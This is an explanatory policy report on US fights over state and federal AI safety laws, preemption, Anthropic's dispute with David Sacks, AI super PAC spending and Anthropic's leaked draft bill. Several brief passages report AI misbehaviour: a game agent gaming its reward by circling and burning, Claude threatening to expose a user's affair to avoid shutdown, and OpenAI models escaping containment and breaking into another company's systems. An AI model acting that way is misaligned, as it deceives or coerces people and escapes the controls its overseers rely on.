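- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to broadband money left over after they have paid for building networks.
- Other agencies must consider making their grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them.
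- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.

The order requires the task force, the Commerce Department and both commissions to consult Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI, and makes him jointly responsible for drafting a preemption bill. The bill must exempt state laws on child safety and on the state's own use of AI, but the order doesn't require an exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

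It does not mention SB 53. It singles out only Colorado's law, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by automated systems. But the Commerce Department's list must include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, so a hostile official could have tried to put it in that category.

The FTC's theory is less threatening to safety laws. The administration argues that if a state requires a company to change a model's truthful answers to avoid discrimination, it forces the company to deceive its customers, and that federal law, which forbids such deception, overrides the state law. A law that makes a developer publish its safety plan does not require it to change any answers. The order gave the FTC 90 days to produce its statement, but the commission did not release a draft for comment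 until July 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

### Where preemption stood in December 2026

By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had preempted state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the administration had some success pressuring individual states. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This suggests that the administration objected to state safety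 laws whoever proposed them, so its opposition alone does not show a grudge against Anthropic.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing the laws Trump had warned them against. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

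The administration tried to bargain with Congress. In March it published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that by June the administration was offering to support federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas of people and age checks in return for preemption of state AI laws. The same month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

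Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate the companies that use AI. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version with what she called "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protected people less than it did. She had not released the full text.

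That change would remove most of what the industry wanted, because a company would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. More than nine-tenths of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so we can learn very little from it about the cost of safety laws for a handful of frontier developers. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so a ban on state AI laws that puts nothing in their place looks unlikely to pass.

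### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

The quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic became public after the defeat of the moratorium and before the executive order. Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it on 13 October 2025. In the speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

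Clark said he was afraid partly because developers grow these systems rather than design them, so nobody fully understands the result. He recalled an AI that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It was steering a boat in a video game race, and had learned to score points by going round in circles and setting the boat on fire, without ever finishing. Clark said modern models can pursue the wrong goal in the same way, and that they had begun to help write the code for their successors.

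Clark's policy proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted developers to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the public, and he urged people to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". In context, he was arguing that companies should have disclosure rules in place before a crisis came, but a suspicious reader could take the remark as a plan to exploit one.

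Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also claimed that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The second claim is much easier to check, and it is wrong. CCIA, which shared Sacks's dislike of state regulation, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Their subjects ranged from deepfakes to rent-setting software, and Anthropic had campaigned on only a few bills about frontier models. Even in the case of SB 53, the sponsor had started working on the subject before Anthropic supported him.

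A week later Amodei published a statement that answered Sacks without naming him. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presents it as a direct response to the post. Much of the statement lists things on which the company and the administration agreed, including a $200 million defence contract and more power plants. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* mocked him for solemnly affirming positions that anyone would expect an American AI executive to hold.

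Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture by writing that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. He also wrote that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

The exemption is good evidence because anyone can read it in the law. The argument about customers is weaker. Startups that build products on Claude are customers, but those that train their own models are competitors, and a company could easily want more customers and fewer competitors.

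### The dispute of August 2026

Sacks had left the White House by the time the argument resumed, and was speaking as a private investor and podcast host. On his podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that an Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's account is hearsay, so it is weak evidence that Amodei made the prediction.

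Amodei answered the charge of capture in a post on X. He wrote that his company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help their smaller competitors, usually by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the enormous cost of computing. On the charge of fear-mongering, he thought the public distrusted AI companies mainly because they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

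Sacks replied that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would have to wait for approval while China carried on without such constraints.

By now he had more to object to than in 2025. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei had written that transparency was the right approach when the risks were uncertain, but that they had since become clear and it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". A law that required models to pass tests before release might make developers wait for permission, which SB 53 does not, and the length of the wait would depend on how well the government ran the process.

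Kahn replied to Sacks that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more federal regulation than an AI company, a joke he borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and that the city still has over 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant is cheap. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so deterring even one of them would matter more than deterring one restaurant. Kahn also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But labelling takes much less time than safety testing, so this example does not address Sacks's worry about delay.

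### The case for capture

The regulatory capture argument can hold even if no one at Anthropic is lying. Many of the costs of obeying a safety law are fixed. A company needs lawyers, testers and someone to write the reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and large firms can spread that expense over far more revenue.

Next, established companies help write the rules. Legislators rarely know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so they ask the firms that do. Those firms recommend their own methods, which cost them almost nothing extra to follow. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits this pattern, since the company said it already did most of what the bill required.

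The last element is public demand for rules. Voters usually ask for rules on a technology only if somebody has alarmed them about it. Amodei opened his essay against the moratorium with a test in which Claude threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. Mittelsteadt called the test "very contrived". A company that sells AI can gain from publicising the technology's dangers, because the warnings advertise how powerful its product is and build support for rules that weaker competitors will struggle to meet.

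To see how much fixed costs could matter, suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The large developer in the table is somewhat smaller than Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August 2026.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden with a $500 million exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
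| Startup | $20 million | 25% of revenue | None |
| Medium-sized rival | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Large developer | $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the startup's cost as a share of revenue is 2,500 times the large developer's, and could easily put it out of business. An exemption would remove that cost. The medium-sized rival would still pay 0.5% of its revenue, 50 times the large developer's share, but that is unlikely to decide whether it survives. A company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would also cross the exemption threshold and take on $5 million in new costs.

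### How well the argument fits the laws

SB 53's revenue threshold defeats the simplest version of the argument, that safety laws overwhelm startups with paperwork. Most startups never train a frontier model and so have no duties under the law, and any that do train one are exempt from the heaviest duties. Anthropic was already well over the threshold when the bill passed, and its proposal to exempt smaller companies is hard to reconcile with an attempt to burden them.

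Startups could still suffer indirectly. Their suppliers might pass on costs or release models later, and investors might worry that a future legislature would lower the threshold. Under SB 53 these effects are probably small, because the law mostly requires large developers to publish documents. The executive order's complaint about fifty different regimes is stronger. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of state AI laws that required contradictory things, and Chilson could offer only that states defined AI in 57 different ways. But even compatible laws can be expensive to follow, since each may require its own report on its own schedule. A revenue threshold solves that problem for small firms only if every state adopts one.

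The charge of regulatory capture is harder for Anthropic to answer when it concerns open models, which anyone can download and modify. Many startups build on open models from companies such as Meta. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, so strict legal duties might lead it to stop publishing its models. Startups would then have to buy access from companies with closed models, such as Anthropic. SB 53 largely avoids this danger because it does not restrict releases.

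Mandatory testing might not avoid it. According to the news site Capital Brief, Amodei denied in July 2026 that he wanted to ban open models but said that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" should have to pass safety tests. The same rule would apply to both, but it would be harder for open models to meet because testers would have to consider what people could do after removing the safeguards. In the same statement, he asked the government to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of someone else's. That policy may have security benefits, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators, which makes it better evidence of capture than anything in SB 53.

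### The rivals who opposed the same rules

If safety laws protect large developers from competition, large developers should want them. OpenAI, Google and Meta could afford to comply at least as easily as Anthropic, but all three opposed SB 1047 and asked for state AI laws to be blocked. Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority. Either these companies misjudged their interests, or they expected safety rules to hurt them more than reduced competition would help them.

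A defender of the capture argument can reply that Anthropic is a special case. It had already built its reputation and procedures around safety, so the same law would burden it less than it would burden Meta, which releases open models. On this view, Anthropic wants to slow down its equals rather than startups. The reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it has to drop Sacks's complaint that the company was damaging "the startup ecosystem".

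The charge of capture also fits the largest technology companies, which wanted to block state AI laws. They sought a ten-year freeze on state rules that would have served them very well and offered nothing in return. They also used fear to promote it. American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, paid for advertisements supporting the moratorium, and its recent advertising included a manufacturer warning that China must not "get the upper hand".

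### Sincere belief and commercial gain

Anthropic's leaders could sincerely believe their warnings and still make money from the resulting laws. There is good evidence that they do believe them. In 2016, before Anthropic existed and when they had no competitors of their own to hold back, Clark and Amodei were writing about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Some of the warnings have held up. Kahn reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the research environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, an episode OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent.

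But people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous can still misjudge what to do about it. If they think their company is unusually responsible, they will find it easy to believe that the best rules are the ones it already follows. This bias could shape a bill as much as a deliberate plan would, even if nobody at the company noticed it.

The timing of Anthropic's change of position does not settle the matter, because it fits two explanations. The company asked California for lighter rules in 2024 and called for binding ones in 2026. Amodei says this is because the risks had become clearer. But strict rules also became much easier for the company to afford over the same period, as its annual revenue pace rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion in August 2026.

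Better evidence would come from cases where safety and profit conflict. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. This counts somewhat in its favour, though the policy also suits its argument for export controls. A stronger test would be whether it supports a rule that would delay its own best model while a competitor's stayed on sale, or whether it keeps asking for strict rules if it falls behind and can no longer easily afford to comply.

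Internal documents could reveal even more. If the staff who chose a threshold had calculated which competitors it would catch, that would support Sacks. If they had worked from estimates of which models were dangerous, and had accepted costs to their own company as a result, that would support Amodei. Whether the laws do any harm is a separate question, which market data would help answer. Economists could look for companies that hold their revenue just below $500 million, or for developers that stop publishing open models after a state passes a safety law. Either finding would show that the rules reduce competition, even if everyone who lobbied for them meant well.

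## New York, Illinois and the super PACs

While Sacks and Amodei argued over who gains from safety laws, New York and Illinois passed their own. New York's legislature passed a demanding bill, the RAISE Act, which the governor then rewrote to resemble California's SB 53. Illinois went further than New York or California by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year. In the 2026 congressional elections, two networks of super PACs spent over $20 million fighting over the candidacy of the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly.

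### How New York's law came to resemble California's

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in 2025. New York's governor can take until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill, and can sign it on condition that legislators amend it in the next session. San Francisco Public Press reports that technology lobbyists exploited this process, which gave them months after the legislature's vote to focus their lobbying on the governor's office.

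Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators resisted, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that their leaders got her to strengthen the draft before she signed the bill on 19 December. In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

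Hochul signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, finds that the amended law closely tracks California's, with a few important differences. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while SB 53 normally gives them 15 days. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York initially passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

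The most visible part of the lobbying was an inexpensive advertising campaign against the bill. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities founded by Meta and IBM, spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on it in about a month. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimates that the advertisements may have reached more than two million people. The talks with the governor's office probably mattered much more, but they were private, so we can't match the companies' requests to the changes as we can for SB 1047. Hochul's use of California's text is consistent with giving the industry what it wanted, but also with simply wanting two large states to have the same rules.

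OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law that Hochul signed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The reference article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, as saying that the California and New York laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". The New York law added little to the companies' obligations, because California already required most of the same things. Supporting it was still a change for OpenAI, which had not endorsed California's SB 53 a few months earlier.

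### Illinois and the outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Like SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it uses the same revenue threshold. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027.

From 2028 each large developer must also hire an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, which no other state requires. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets detailed rules on the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, update them every month, and send a summary to the company's officers and directors every quarter. Only the attorney general can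 enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. But the audit addresses a weakness in SB 53, which gives California few ways to find out that a developer has broken its framework.

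TechNet, the trade association that had wanted a moratorium on state frontier laws, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them, Springfield Business Journal reported. This is a fair point, since AI auditors have nothing comparable to the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors can rely on. Anthropic had made a similar argument against SB 1047.

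Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, even though Anthropic belongs to TechNet. The bill passed with broad support from both parties. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the opposition from the rest of the technology lobby as fierce. Support from two of the companies facing the audits must have made it harder for that lobby to call them unworkable.

OpenAI was less willing to accept liability. It had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, which would have let developers avoid liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. That bill conflicted with the shared liability that Anthropic had proposed to California in 2024. OpenAI could support both audits and a liability shield without contradicting itself, because an audit is a predictable expense, but damages after a catastrophe could bankrupt even a very large company.

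### Who funds Leading the Future

Leading the Future has raised more through its super PACs than the other election network. It favors light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Fortune (2025) described its position on regulation as aligned with that of Sacks, who was then at the White House.

Less than the promised sum had arrived by the end of the year. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which it filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $50.1 million in contributions for 2025:

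- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August, credited equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on 12 September.
- Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000 on 22 August.

Andreessen and Horowitz together gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of technology companies' political spending. OpenAI's president is among the network's biggest donors, but OpenAI itself does not appear in the 2025 filing, so calling the network OpenAI's super PAC is inaccurate.

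The main super PAC, Leading the Future, passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Building the Future, added later, supports candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a dark-money nonprofit, Build American AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

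The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races, by Citation Needed's count. It spent half of the money supporting Republicans, 28% supporting Democrats, and the remaining $8.2 million attacking Bores.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First Action is a nonprofit at the centre of a rival network that formed in response to Leading the Future and supports stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, heads the nonprofit. Its affiliates are a super PAC called Public First, the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which is for Republicans and is led by the former Utah congressman Chris Stewart.

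Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. FEC filings cannot confirm either gift, because federal election law does not require this kind of nonprofit to report its donors, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) explains.

In the February announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that few organised efforts existed on the other side. It listed the policies it wanted the nonprofit to support, including transparency rules, export controls on chips, and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. It denied that these policies served its own interests, arguing that they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", which answers only part of the charge of regulatory capture.

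When Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift, it said that both were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence the election of any candidate. But a group with $40 million set aside for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns, so the gifts could still increase the network's election spending.

The network's election money came largely from donors whose names are not public. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million directly from Public First Action. If the nonprofit followed Anthropic's condition, that $15.4 million came from donors other than Anthropic.

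Public First Action had other donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had not yet added to its first $20 million, which was no more than a quarter of the total. Transformer, which covers AI politics and is often sympathetic to safety rules, criticized the lack of disclosure in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Secrecy about donors is especially awkward for a group that campaigns for AI companies to be more open.

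Gifts from Anthropic's staff are easier to trace. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, employees gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, including the $1 million from Amodei in May. Four other employees gave $2.1 million between 8 and 11 June, about two weeks before Bores's primary. This money could be spent on campaigns, so it is better evidence that people at Anthropic wanted to affect elections than the corporate gifts are.

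### The Bores primary

Bores ran for Congress in the 23 June Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. He had once worked for the data company Palantir and was not widely known. By mid-February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against him. A week after Anthropic announced its first gift, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the Jobs and Democracy PAC had then spent an initial $450,000 to support him.

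Leading the Future eventually spent $8.2 million against Bores, and the Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything they spent on primaries across the country. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million promoting Micah Lasher, an Assembly member whom Nadler supported, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

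Each side criticized the money behind the other. Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, called Bores "bought and sold" by Anthropic. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other state legislators and members of Congress from regulating AI, as Fortune (2026) reported before the vote.

Lasher won, and Bores came a close second among five candidates. Leading the Future had defeated its main target, but Lasher also supported the RAISE Act. He had co-sponsored it and campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result was neither a simple win for the industry's money nor a sign that candidates would abandon AI safety.

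The advertising's effect is hard to judge. Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one and he still lost, but Lasher had the retiring congressman's support and Bloomberg's money, neither of which had anything to do with AI. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him better known. Bot Mutiny reported him saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Bores's backers had also wanted a symbolic victory. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

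There is little sign that the campaign frightened other legislators, if that was its aim. Illinois legislators were considering SB 315 while the attacks on Bores continued, and Pritzker signed it about two weeks after Bores lost. Leading the Future also seems to have become reluctant to use the method again. An unnamed person familiar with the network's strategy said it was unlikely to repeat such an attack, according to an account on the website of Encode, the advocacy group that had sponsored California's bills. The network spent almost nothing against any other candidate.

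### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, most of it before the general election. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) covers the closest contests in November, and the table gives some of the results.

| Race | Network | Candidate and amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 25th House district | Leading the Future | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Won |
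| Florida, 25th House district | Public First | $857,426 for Scott Singer, Republican | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| Montana, 1st House district | Leading the Future | $590,428 for Aaron Flint, Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won |

The two networks opposed each other in Florida's 25th district. Public First had also spent about $740,000 there against another Republican, Daniel Franzese, so in total it spent roughly six times as much as Leading the Future, and it lost. But Moskowitz was a sitting Democrat in a good year for his party, and most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. Party probably explains these results better than AI money does.

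The super PAC money may have hurt Graham in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Both networks mostly avoided contests like that one. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A super PAC can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and the winners may still be grateful. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency groups won every race where they backed such a candidate, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

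Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is a fair description of how its opponent did, but much of the public anger was about data centres and jobs, so the results are weak evidence that voters wanted laws on catastrophic risk.

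### How officials treated the money

There is little public evidence that White House officials or members of Congress objected to Anthropic's donations in particular. Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture four months before the first gift, so the donations cannot have prompted it. Trump attacked the company about two weeks after the first gift, but he did so during the dispute over military use of Claude.

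Relations had improved by September 2026, two months after the second gift, when Amodei attended a summit of AI executives with Trump. According to Lansing, the two had a private dinner beforehand and reportedly discussed AI regulation. Trump may have resented the company's gifts, but they evidently did not end his contact with Amodei.

Anthropic did treat its political spending as a risk. It specifically mentioned contributions and support for political organisations when it warned investors about political backlash, in a passage Lansing quotes.

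Officials had less reason to complain about Leading the Future, which, like the White House, wanted federal preemption of state AI laws. Fortune reported that the group's donors also included former members of Trump's administration. If officials disliked Anthropic's spending but tolerated its rivals', that alone would not prove a personal grudge, because the two networks backed opposite policies.

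Party loyalty explains the spending less well. By Citation Needed's October count, the Public First network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. But $13.2 million of the Democratic total was spent supporting Bores. In all other races combined, the network spent more than twice as much on Republicans as on Democrats.

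## The federal rules the companies proposed in 2026, and Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic published a plan for a federal safety law in June 2026. When the company's draft bill leaked in October, safety advocates who often sided with Anthropic complained that it was much weaker than the plan.

### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California's SB 53 sets its computing threshold at 10^26 operations and has no spending test, so it requires less of a well-funded company with little revenue.

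The framework deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Developers would publish a safety plan, as in California, and a risk report every six months. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to a federal agency. The theft of a model's weights would count as a serious incident even if nobody got hurt, unlike under SB 53.

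Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish its own opinion. Anthropic recognised that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases.

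Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, though it listed options instead of choosing one. An agency might fine a developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency could act if the developer skipped its reports, used an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, the law might require the agency to go to court before acting and to treat all developers alike. The government had barred Anthropic from federal work four months earlier, so the company had an interest in equal treatment.

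Much of this reversed what Anthropic had told California in 2024, when it opposed most enforcement before a catastrophe was imminent and wanted to leave contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The framework includes contractors, and its blocking power does not require an imminent catastrophe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible".

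Anthropic said Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only on the subjects those rules covered. A developer that followed the federal rules would get no immunity from lawsuits under state law.

### Other proposals before Congress

OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The order asked developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

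That week Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also released the draft that became their FRONTIER Act. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework. LawAI still advised Congress not to pass it as written, because it overrode too much state law and gave federal agencies too little power.

Senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill too. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported in September that this bill was the most likely route to a law that year, but that the negotiators disagreed about how far it should go. Sample text from a leading developer could therefore have influenced several bills, even if no one introduced it as a separate bill.

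### The leaked draft, clause by clause

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. The account of its provisions below draws on Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to decide which risks a developer must plan for. A high threshold is more harmful when it limits the government's power to step in, because officials could not use the bill to stop a model that was likely to kill 40 people.

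The risk also had to be foreseeable and imminent. SB 53 requires only that a risk be foreseeable and material. Imminence is much harder to show, because a dangerous model usually makes a disaster more likely without anyone knowing when one might happen.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator hoping for repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

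The department could not block the model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model.

Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, and both bills leave child safety laws in place. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as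 a safe model, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter.

Hashim, a critic of the draft, thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good rules on how companies protect their systems, and it dealt with containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic presented the draft as a translation of its framework into legislative language, but the two differ on most of the disputed points.

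| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government can act against a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, or missing or defective evaluations (one option) | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the harm thresholds |
| Who qualifies as an evaluator | Published standards, with licensing to be explored | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Who pays the evaluator | Government or pooled industry money suggested | The developer may pay |
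| Updating the rules | An agency may keep guidance current | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models |
| State laws | Override only if federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

The framework had already mentioned making the agency go to court, but the draft's imminence test was closer to what Anthropic had wanted from California in 2024 than to what it had published in June.

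### A dangerous model under the draft

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 14 days. Its evaluator finds that the model can guide a biology graduate through making a virus more contagious, and that anyone can bypass its safeguards in an afternoon.

The 72-hour deadline applies only if the evaluator decides that the risk is imminent. If it thinks the risk is serious but not imminent, the department may learn of the problem too late. Suppose the evaluator does report, on day 3.

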